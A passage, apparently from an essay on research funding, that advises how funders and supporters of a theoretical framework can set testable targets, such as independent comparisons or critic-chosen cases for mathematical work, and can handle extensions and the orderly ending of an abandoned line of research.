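The supporters should also estimate how likely this result is if their framework is right. If their estimate is low, the funder may prefer to start with a cheaper test. Someone with no stake in the framework should then run the comparison.

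A mainly mathematical framework needs a different kind of result. The number of theorems is a poor target because AI systems can now produce proofs easily. A better target is for the central definition to give sensible answers in five cases chosen by a critic, or for somebody to measure how closely a real system meets a theorem's premises. A doctoral student can set a smaller target, such as solving one problem named by a researcher from another school within a year.

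The agreement should list the delays that justify an extension, such as an instrument arriving late. A claim to be making progress shouldn't be enough. If supporters want more time for another reason, they can apply again with a new prediction and compete with the rival for the money.

A group that stops work on a framework should also leave something others can use. The funder can support the group for a few months while it publishes its data, software and failed attempts, and can keep one or two people on the problem if the field is large enough. The group should also write down what would make the framework worth trying again. For example, when astronomers could not detect the shift in the stars that a moving Earth should cause, a better telescope would have been a reason to try again.
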